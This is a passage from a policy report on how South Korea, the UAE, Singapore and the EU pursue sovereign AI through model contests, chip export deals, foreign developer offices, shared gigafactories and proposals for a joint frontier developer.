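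Greater size has not helped the Korean models much so far. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, more than any other Korean model, yet it had the lowest index score of the four in August. SK Telecom's earlier A.X K1 has 519 billion, and Upstage planned to expand its model from about 100 billion to 200 billion and then 300 billion. Even K-EXAONE 2.0 is about a quarter of the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

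LG has since trained its model further and released it as K-EXAONE 2.5. In LG's own tests, the new version beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by a point or two on three of four agentic tasks but lost to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on three of the four. 이 (2026) points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that Flash is DeepSeek's lightweight model. The same article reports that even in Korean, K-EXAONE 2.0 had scored below DeepSeek and Qwen on a test of expert knowledge.

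Much of the gap comes from the teams' limited computing power. In the second half of 2026, each remaining team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors, up from 768. A B200 can do roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a team used all 1,000 for a single six-month run at 40% of peak speed, it would do about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to the training compute of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and a fifth of GPT-5's. If all three teams pooled their processors, they would reach only two-thirds of GPT-5's compute, although the companies can add their own machines.

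### Korean industry and American partners

South Korea's memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, contribute little directly to the contest because their largest sales are abroad, where AI spending is highest. SemiAnalysis warns that the country's ambitions may not suit the two companies' shareholders.

Electronics, telecoms and internet companies help more because they can get a model to users. SK Telecom has built its model into large commercial services and tested it in defence, manufacturing, law and tax. Upstage has connected its model to the web portal Daum and works with FuriosaAI, a Korean maker of AI chips. LG plans versions of its model for power generation, chemicals and biotechnology. The ministry lost the company that has long dominated the Korean internet when it removed Naver.

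The government is also creating demand for Korean models. "AI for Everyone", a public chatbot and agent service run by groups led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, was due to open on 15 December 2026. At least 50% of each group's model use must come from its own models, designed and trained in South Korea, and at least another 30% from other Korean companies' models. Foreign models can make up at most 20%, and their use is not subsidized. The ministry has budgeted 250 billion won for the service in 2027 and expects it to handle ten million users a day, according to 서 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

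These quotas guarantee Korean developers users, whose feedback could improve their models. But users may get worse answers than they would from foreign services. The government says the service reaches 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones. An industry insider quoted by ITHome asked which foreign models the government had used for the comparison, how it had measured performance and how much the result depended on foreign models inside the service.

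South Korea is also working with American chip companies. Nvidia and the university KAIST have set up a joint laboratory worth $300 million over five years, of which $250 million is computing time from Nvidia's Korean cloud partners. The laboratory plans to publish at least a million Korean-language training samples in 2027, because many existing datasets are translations, according to UA.News' *Nvidia та KAIST планують оприлюднити 1 млн корейськомовних зразків для ШІ*. It will not build another foundation model. AMD has agreed a broader partnership with the ministry and argues that a mix of hardware suppliers gives a country more choice. These deals could ease the shortage of data and computing, but they also tie Korean developers more closely to American hardware.

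### The merits of selection by elimination

A contest protects a government from committing all its resources to the wrong company. LG led every category in January, but by August its model had the lowest benchmark score of the four. If the ministry had given all its processors to LG after the first review, it would have had no comparable team to turn to.

The ministry initially passed over Motif, which joined the contest late with a small research team and built the highest-scoring model. All four models ranked above the main ones from Europe and Canada on the index, according to Seoul Shinmun's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026). Six months of processors cost the state about 40 billion won ($30 million) a team, roughly a fortieth of what Canada has promised Cohere. This comparison makes the contest look somewhat better than it should, since LG and SK Telecom have large businesses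 of their own to draw on.

But the ministry then eliminated the team that had come closest to its performance goal. In August the contest arguably gave benchmark scores too little weight, because the goal was near-frontier performance while most of the points were for other things. Usefulness is a reasonable thing to reward in a model meant for factories and public offices, but rewarding it leads to a different winner than rewarding benchmark scores would.

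Elimination also hurts companies that the country still needs. Seoul Shinmun reported in September that the losers' share prices had plunged and that capable companies now carried the stigma of failure. This helps explain why Naver and Kakao stayed away from the extra round. A government could avoid some of the damage by cutting a team's funding without announcing a loser, but taxpayers would find it harder to check how officials chose.

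The six-month reviews were also slow for this field. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon questioned whether a system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changed every three to six months.

### The separate frontier programme

The ministry still plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. A month later it intends to start a frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money. Most of this will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors, and 800 billion won will pay for training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The state will receive equity for its investment, and private investors must also contribute. An opposition lawmaker put the expected private share at 11 trillion won.

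Bae first considered giving this work to the contest's two winners. He told parliament that moving from about 1,000 processors per company to more than 10,000 could look like favouritism, so the ministry will hold a new competition open to other companies too (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The finalists may get some preference.

The two programmes could easily overlap. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to keep funding the other programme. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University says the first project also set out to build a frontier model, and wants the government to state what the new one should achieve and by when. Both were interviewed for *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Bae replies that industry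 also needs cheaper, specialised models, while the frontier programme would deal with cyber threats and hard scientific problems.

Vice minister Ryu Je-myung has set a more modest goal than the original 95%. He considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and wants to come close to the best Chinese models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The planned computing power is enough for that. Even if the new processors were no faster than B200s, 10,000 of them could do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in six months, seven times the largest Chinese training runs estimated by October 2026. Korean developers would still have to learn to use that much computing power well, and Chinese developers will have advanced further by the time the machines are running.

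On 2 December the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget that gives the science ministry 4.6 trillion won for processors, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The ministry had been waiting for that vote before inviting companies to apply.

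## United Arab Emirates and Singapore: hosting foreign developers' data centres and offices

While South Korea pays companies to train models at home, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore have put more effort into attracting foreign developers. The UAE mainly offers one of the five parts of hosting, sites for data centres, and Singapore mainly offers another, a base for staff. The developers keep their headquarters and most of the authority over their models abroad.

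### What the UAE gives for American chips

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and US governments announced an AI campus near Abu Dhabi with room for 5 gigawatts of data centres. The UAE supplies the land, the energy and much of the capital. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

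The UAE doesn't have 5 gigawatts of spare power. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that the first gigawatt alone, at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's existing data centres. The full 5-gigawatt campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. The UAE's advantage is that it can add power quickly, because state-backed companies plan the power plants, the grid and much of the demand together. One $6.1 billion project will combine solar panels and batteries to supply a gigawatt around the clock from 2027.

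American officials had long feared that chips sent to the Gulf would end up in China. The main Emirati company in the exchange is G42, an AI group controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that Microsoft agreed the same year to invest $1.5 billion in G42, in a deal backed by security assurances. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the new campus's computing is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, whose customers will face stricter checks.

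### Who may receive the chips

A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) described a draft deal for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The first permits did not cover G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, wants the department to publish those requirements.

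In principle, 35,000 such chips are enough to train a very large model. Even if they were no faster than South Korea's B200s, they could do about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in six months at 40% of peak speed. That is as much as xAI used for Grok 4. But G42 also sells computing to governments and companies, so it is unlikely to use all its chips for one training run.

In July 2026 a new American rule let certain organisations in the UAE import advanced AI chips without a licence. The table is based on the text in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

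| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No |
| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-linked investment company | Yes, but the department intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless the department adds them to the list |

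G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 2027 or apply again. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a condition. Becoming American could mean anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority of the shares. G42 has held exploratory talks about such a sale, and Emirati officials have indicated that the company plans to become mostly American-owned, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

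American ownership would secure G42's supply of chips but damage one of its main products. The company offers "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, letting them run their systems on its machines while supposedly keeping legal and political control. But American law enforcement can use a warrant to obtain data that an American company holds anywhere in the world, so G42 would lose much of what distinguishes it from Microsoft or Amazon.

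The Commerce Department justified the July rule partly by citing the UAE's support in the war against Iran. Critics in Congress point to another connection, a January 2025 agreement by Sheikh Tahnoon and others to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict of interest. G42's approval lapses automatically unless officials act, so the company needs to stay on good terms with Washington.

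Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, another state-backed AI company, received permission for the same number of chips in November 2025. But the UAE is the only country in the Middle East with the new export status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. HUMAIN therefore has less freedom to buy chips, but the deadline to become American doesn't apply to it. It has also promised computing capacity to Canada's Cohere, so its plans don't depend only on American developers.

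### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster whose first phase is 200 megawatts. G42 pays for the buildings, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The Emirati side therefore takes on the construction risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also names Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners but does not identify the owner of the chips.

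In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said Stargate UAE would cost more than $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies that figure to all 5 gigawatts, but Reuters applies it to the first gigawatt. Reuters' version is much more plausible, because at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $190 billion.

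By August, the data centre company Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment. It expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, though, The National reported that it was unclear how far the work had progressed and that everything after the first phase was still only planned. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts in 2026, but OpenAI and Khazna both say 200 megawatts. Even that would be over three times the capacity that Mistral's data centre commitments in France and Sweden would pay for.

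The war with Iran has changed the plans for the later phases of Stargate UAE. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed its location, near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters' sources expect the later phases to be spread across the country, with air defences and some facilities underground.

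Splitting up the campus would raise costs, since each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. It would also make the UAE less attractive for large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together. Inference would be affected less, and the campus's backers have emphasised serving users within 3,200 kilometres, an area with nearly half the world's population.

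### Shares in American developers

The UAE also invests in the developers themselves. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on moral and national security grounds but later changed its mind. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round and joined xAI's $20 billion round. MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

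Another of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies, Judan, agreed in March to buy 50.1% of Alpha Wave Global, a Miami investment firm with shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI's parent, SpaceX (Semafor, *Abu Dhabi’s Judan buys major stake in US AI investor*, 2026). Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a further OpenAI financing of $20 billion to $30 billion in November (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026).

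These investments have been profitable. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts MGX's paper profit on Anthropic at about $20 billion after Anthropic listed on Nasdaq. That is about 2% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in its previous funding round, so MGX probably owns only a few per cent of the company.

A holding of that size carries little formal power. MGX has announced no board seats or special voting rights at any of the three developers, whereas Microsoft got a seat on G42's board when it invested $1.5 billion. The shares also did not exempt Emirati users from the American licensing order of June 2026. The UAE may have more influence as a source of future funding, because developers that need ever larger funding rounds have a reason to lobby for good relations with it.

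### Falcon and K2 Think

The UAE also trains its own models. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then one of the leading open-weight models. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 4 × 10²⁴ training operations. That is twice the estimate for South Korea's much later A.X K1, but less than a hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

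K2 Think, a reasoning model from Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, followed in 2025. Its first version was built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, even though the UAE had promised to cut its AI ties with China. The university trained the base model for the second version itself. A third line of models, Core42's Jais, specialises in Arabic.

None of these models is near the frontier. In August 2026 even South Korea's Motif 3, the best model from outside the United States and China, was well behind the leaders, so the Emirati models must have been further behind. They may still be useful for Arabic, or for countries that cannot train their own models. Al Olama presents them as something the UAE can export to such countries.

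### How Singapore recruits AI companies

Singapore is short of land, and its climate makes data centres expensive to cool. Data centres already use about 7% of its electricity, so the government selects new ones partly for their energy efficiency and strategic value, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). Offices need far less space and power. More than 40 AI companies opened or announced offices in Singapore in 2026, according to Bloomberg's count in The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*. Almost half are American, and most of those chose Singapore for their first office in Asia. About a fifth are European, and fewer are Chinese.

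Singapore's officials often approach companies before they are well known. After Mistral released its first model in 2023, a senior official from Singapore's defence ministry called the company. About three days later, some of the ministry's most senior people visited Mistral's tiny Paris office. Mistral opened its Singapore office in November 2026 and plans to double its staff there to about 200. Officials also used the Formula 1 race in October to host start-up founders, several of whom left planning to open an office in Singapore.

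Once a company decides to come to Singapore, the Economic Development Board, the government's investment agency, gives it an account manager who helps it find lawyers and recruiters, arranges meetings with regulators, and introduces it to banks and other possible customers. Sujith Abraham, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American start-up Sierra, said the introductions mattered most. A Singapore bank might not answer a stranger's email for weeks, but it will usually listen to someone the board has introduced. This help costs the government little compared with buying shares or building a supercomputer.

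Singapore also benefits because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer ChatGPT or Claude in Hong Kong, its main rival as a financial centre. In April, Goldman Sachs cut off employees in Hong Kong, including those only visiting, from Anthropic's models. A trader at another global bank there said he and his colleagues feared falling behind competitors who could still use Claude. These restrictions give international banks a reason to put their AI work in Singapore. But Singapore can't preserve this advantage by itself, because American developers decide where to offer their models.

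### What the offices do

Most of the known work at foreign developers' Singapore offices is selling AI and helping customers use it. When Anthropic opened its office there in October, five of its first 12 job advertisements were for sales, and most of the others were for finance. Mistral has promised research on advanced manufacturing, robotics and AI for governments, which could bring more technical work. Neither company has announced that it will train its main models in Singapore.

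Pushan Dutt, an economist at the business school Insead, expects few research benefits in the short term. He thinks the economic gains could still be large if the offices help local banks, hospitals and manufacturers use AI well. Singapore is well placed to do this because most of its people already use generative AI. The government also wants to train 100,000 workers to combine AI with their existing professions.

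The offices are less likely to lead to a domestic frontier developer, because a salesperson at Anthropic does not learn to build advanced models the way DeepMind's researchers in London did. Singapore's best-known home-grown model, Sea-Lion, specialises in South-East Asian languages and is far behind the leading models.

### If the foreign companies left

A useful test for both countries is what they would still control if a foreign developer left or its home government ordered it to stop serving them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that smaller states can realistically control inference, data and how they use AI, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

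If OpenAI alone left Stargate UAE, the UAE would keep the land, the power plants and G42's buildings. Any of the other seven American companies on the approved list could take over the site and bring in chips without a licence. The UAE would find it harder to keep OpenAI's chips, because American rules also cover transfers within the country. OpenAI could transfer the chips to a government agency without a licence, but would need one to sell them to most Emirati companies.

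The UAE would lose much more if Washington withdrew. G42 could keep running the chips it had already installed, but it would struggle to replace them, and the campus would lose its American tenants. If G42 had received all 35,000 chips, it could run more than 500 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 64 chips each. The UAE would still have capable AI, but it would depend on a Chinese model after promising to give up Chinese technology. If G42 had become an American company by then, the UAE might not control those chips.

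The UAE has some protection against this outcome. G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, which both have influence in Washington and would lose money if it happened. Emirati funds also invest heavily in American AI, but a threat to stop investing would work more slowly than an export order, which takes effect the same day.

Singapore has much less money at risk because it has built little for these companies. If Anthropic closed its office, some of the staff would probably join local firms, and banks could buy a model from another developer. The greater danger is losing access to all American models at once. That would leave Singapore with Chinese and European models and put it in a worse position than Hong Kong is in now.

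Chip smuggling could cause friction between Singapore and Washington. American investigators suspect that advanced Nvidia chips reach China through South-East Asia, and they are looking into a former executive of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Singapore's government has promised to help with American checks and to punish companies that break local law. China can also exert power over companies in Singapore, as it did when it forced Meta to give up Manus.

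## European Union: shared computing and proposals for a joint developer

The UAE and Singapore rely on foreign developers, but the European Union wants its own companies to be able to train and run models in Europe. It plans to help pay for up to seven large data centres, called AI gigafactories, and has started a small competition for a European frontier model. It has not founded a developer that could use a gigafactory to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic. Some researchers want European countries to found one jointly, with or without partners on other continents.

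### Money spent, committed and hoped for

The EU has already paid for shared supercomputers through EuroHPC, a body it runs with participating countries. One of them, JUPITER in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A network of 19 "AI factories", some still under construction, gives researchers and companies access to supercomputers.

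The gigafactories would be several times larger. They are part of InvestAI, a programme announced by European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in February 2025. InvestAI aimed to mobilise €200 billion, but €150 billion of that was a pledge by private companies and investors. Another €20 billion was for gigafactories, and this amount had grown to about €30 billion by July 2026.

Groups of companies will build and operate the sites, while the EU and national governments buy computing time on them. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the EU will pay up to €500 million for each of four medium sites and up to €1 billion for each of three large ones. A fifth of this money, or up to €1 billion, is for the first phase of construction. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*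 (2026) describes only about €1 billion of EU money as firm, which matches the amount for the first phase.

| Source | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1bn | Committed |
| EU, second phase | €4bn | Depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget |
| National governments | About €5bn | Expected to match the EU's share |
| Private investors | At least €20bn | Hoped for |

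EuroHPC JU explains that a government's funding commitment lapses if none of the winning sites is in its country. Each government is therefore mostly offering to help pay for a data centre in its own country rather than contributing to a common pool.

EuroHPC has not chosen any gigafactory sites. Bids were due on 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets. The deadline for large sites moved to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Winners must start operating within 18 months of signing a contract, so the first gigafactory will probably open in 2028.

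Demand is also uncertain. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said officials had expected four or five proposals in the first round of interest but received 77, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Since then, some applicants have become sceptical. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews in which industry experts said that very few companies wanted to rent computing to train their own models. The rules require an even split between training and inference, but the experts put current demand at 30% training and 70% inference. Public money will pay only for chips, so the companies must cover buildings, electricity and staff.

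### Seven European sites and one American one

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis and the largest AI data centre in operation, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The EU has set minimum chip numbers for its sites but no comparable power figure. The table therefore assumes 2 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of server and network power, which is roughly what Nvidia's recent systems use. Agence Europe gives the first-phase figure for medium sites.

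| Site | Advanced chips | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Medium gigafactory, first phase | 25,000 | 50 MW |
| Medium gigafactory, finished | 75,000 | 150 MW |
| Large gigafactory, finished | 100,000 | 200 MW |
| All seven, finished | 600,000 | 1,200 MW |
| Colossus 2, September 2026 | About 470,000 at 2 kW each | 946 MW |

Europe's whole programme would be slightly larger than one American site that was running about two years earlier. Even that estimate may be too high, because at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion would pay for only about 900 megawatts.

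A single large gigafactory could still train a very large model. If its chips were as fast as Nvidia's B200 and ran at 40% of peak speed, it could do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in six months, nearly three times what xAI used for Grok 4. But no developer is likely to get a whole site for six months, since half of the capacity is for inference and many customers will share the rest.

### A competition for a European frontier model

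The EU's only programme aimed directly at a frontier model is far smaller. In February 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) invited proposals for a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

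The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model*. Europe's most powerful AI factory has about 25,000 processors. If the whole network had four times as many, or 100,000, the EUROPA consortium would get up to 2,500. At the speed assumed earlier for Britain's Isambard-AI, those processors could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, or half of what OpenAI used for GPT-5.

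EUROPA could still be valuable for smaller languages that commercial developers neglect. But with half the compute of a leading 2025 model, it would need a large advance in efficiency to outperform the leading models.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the Commission also proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which would steer public spending towards European cloud services. According to the proposal (European Commission, 2026), three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The act was still a proposal in mid-November, and its supporters hope to pass it in late 2027.

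The proposal sorts cloud services into four levels. The table draws on the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) for the first three and on Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* for the fourth.

| Level | Main conditions | Who would have to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has a legal base in the EU and keeps its equipment and customers' data there | All public bodies, as a minimum |
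| 2 | Staff are in the EU, and an auditor confirms that a foreign state can't read the data or disrupt the service | Public bodies whose work affects public order, at level 2, 3 or 4 depending on a risk assessment |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens, and no foreign state or company controls the provider unless the Commission has approved its country | As above |
| 4 | The provider has full control of its software supply chain, without foreign interference | As above, for an estimated 1% of public services |

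Level 2 addresses the risk of a cut-off like the American one that Europeans experienced in June 2026. A foreign-owned provider would have to show that its home government could not make it enforce an embargo in Europe, which an American company could hardly do. But the levels do not cover hardware, so even a level 4 service could run on Nvidia chips.

The proposal has generous exceptions. A public body could ignore the levels if no recognised service met its needs or if the cost would be disproportionate. Buyers of innovative cloud and AI products would have to consider a bidder's contribution to European technology, but it could not be the deciding factor. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* reports that only 15 of 120 points are meant purely to favour European bidders. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) concludes that the act is more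 likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives.

The act would do slightly more for frontier models. At least three member states could pool computing time for a "frontier AI priority project", and the EU would at least match their contribution if it had enough capacity. A successful project could get more compute than EUROPA, but the act would not guarantee money for salaries or for the next model.

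### What shared computing leaves out

Besides a data centre, a developer needs people who decide what to train, a team that learns from each failed run, and income to pay for the next one. The gigafactories will rent computing to many organisations with different aims. Mistral is the European company that comes closest to being a developer that could use a whole gigafactory, but it is building its own data centres instead.

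The gigafactories will also depend on American suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips after a trade deal with the United States. The letters should make shortages less likely, but they do not bind the American government, which decides on export licences.

Shared computing is still useful to universities and small companies that could not otherwise afford it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooling capability regionally as one part of a wider strategy for countries without a frontier developer. But reaching the frontier would also require a developer to use the computing, and under several proposals governments would found one together.

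### Versions of a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have funded jointly since the 1950s. Von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to it when she announced InvestAI. The comparison is loose, because CERN's scientists share a research programme as well as a machine. Proposals for an actual "CERN for AI" differ mainly in who would belong and whether the laboratory would compete with companies:

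- CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has campaigned since 2018 for a shared centre for open research. It would train scientists and publish results but would not need to sell a product.
- The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint in 2025 for a European institution that would build advanced and trustworthy models itself.
- A 2023 proposal called MAGIC would create a single international laboratory and ban everyone else from building the most advanced AI.
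- Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects.

Belfield's version of a joint developer would have the best access to money and chips. Belfield assumes that a leading training run in 2030 could need a 5-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Allies would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a company or a single country. But the United States would have to share decisions with its allies, which it did not do in June 2026.

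CERN's budget is a poor guide to what a joint AI developer would cost. Its annual budget of about 1.4 billion Swiss francs would cover roughly two weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. A joint developer would also have to keep up with competitors that release better models every few months, which CERN does not have to do with particle accelerators.

### Leicht's argument for a coalition

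Days after the June cut-off, the policy researcher Anton Leicht published *The Moonshot* (2026), a plan for a joint developer without the United States. The project would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, and countries such as Norway and Switzerland could cooperate. Europe would bring most of the money, Canada would bring researchers, and Canada and Australia could host data centres.

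Leicht begins the argument by asking readers to assume that the best AI systems will threaten the state's monopoly on violence and give their owners an economic and military lead that weaker systems can't match. Leicht is among those who dispute the plan's premises, but thinks the evidence for them is growing. The main objection, which Leicht also raises, is that staying close behind the leaders may be enough. Chinese open-weight models trail the leaders by only a few months, though even that lag matters in cyber defence. Leicht also acknowledges that the current technical approach could fail, and that a different one might then let other countries catch up.

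If frontier AI is decisive, Leicht's case also requires the coalition to reach the frontier and stay there. A developer a year behind would protect members from a cut-off but leave them exposed to rivals with better systems. Members could already get similar protection against a cut-off by downloading a Chinese model.

Leicht also claims that no ally can rely on access to American models. The June order supports this well, because the administration was acting on domestic concerns and barely considered the effect abroad. But the order was short and left customers free to use other American models. Leicht still considers access agreements and closer economic ties the "best shot" at a good outcome, but doubts that they would restrain an administration that pays little attention to long-term consequences.

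A joint European developer that used Nvidia chips would still depend on the US government, which could cut off its chip supply. A chip embargo would do harm more slowly than a cut-off from American models, but the developer would need new chips for each generation of models. Europeans who distrust Washington therefore have more reason to stockpile chips or develop alternatives than to assume that a joint developer would be independent.

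Leicht argues that no middle power could pay for a frontier developer alone. Private investors have little reason to fund a developer in second place, since Meta has struggled and xAI now rents some of its computing to Anthropic, so governments would have to pay. Anthropic has recently been spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, which is less than 1% of Germany's yearly output. Germany could afford the first year, but not many more if the cost kept multiplying. A single country could also choose a cheaper goal, as South Korea has by aiming to match the best Chinese models.

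Leicht invites readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea would never work.

### Could the coalition build it?

Matching Anthropic's spending of $40 billion a year would take about 0.2% of the combined yearly output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which is roughly $25 trillion. If that spending grew 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, it would reach $490 billion after two years, or 2% of output, which many countries consider a normal defence budget. After three years, it would reach 7%. The coalition's best chance would be to survive until the leading developers' spending slows. But the EU has so far committed €1 billion to gigafactories, and nothing suggests that its members are ready to spend 40 times as much every year.

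Europe has some leverage in the chip supply chain through ASML's chip-making machines, and Japan and South Korea hold other important positions in it. Leicht thinks those two countries are unlikely to join reliably, so the coalition could start without the members that would most strengthen its position on chips.

Europe and Canada have many AI researchers but few who have managed the largest training runs, because most people with that experience work for American or Chinese companies. A joint developer would have to offer competitive pay and enough compute to attract them. It might also take staff from Mistral and Cohere unless it was built around one of those companies.

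The first gigafactory will probably open more than three years after the EU announced the plan. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, they will have risen more than 40-fold in that time. Building a gigawatt data centre takes about two years, which means much of the delay comes from agreeing on money, rules and sites before construction starts.

A developer has to decide quickly which experiments get chips and when to abandon a failing run, but European projects often give each participant a claim on the result. Gaia-X, an attempt to connect European cloud providers under common rules, had a more basic problem, as its chief executive later said there was "never a common definition of what digital sovereignty means", according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. A joint developer would need one chief executive who controls the budget, and governments would have to accept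 that most of the spending might happen in another country.

Leicht expects Washington to press members of the coalition separately. It could offer one government data centres and an exemption from export controls, or threaten another over trade or defence. Leicht leaves Britain, Japan and South Korea out of the first group partly because they need American security guarantees, but so do Australia and, within the EU, Poland and the Baltic states. To stop members from leaving, Leicht would have them commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance. This would make the coalition more stable but harder to join, since each parliament would give up control before seeing a result.

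### What Galileo and Airbus suggest

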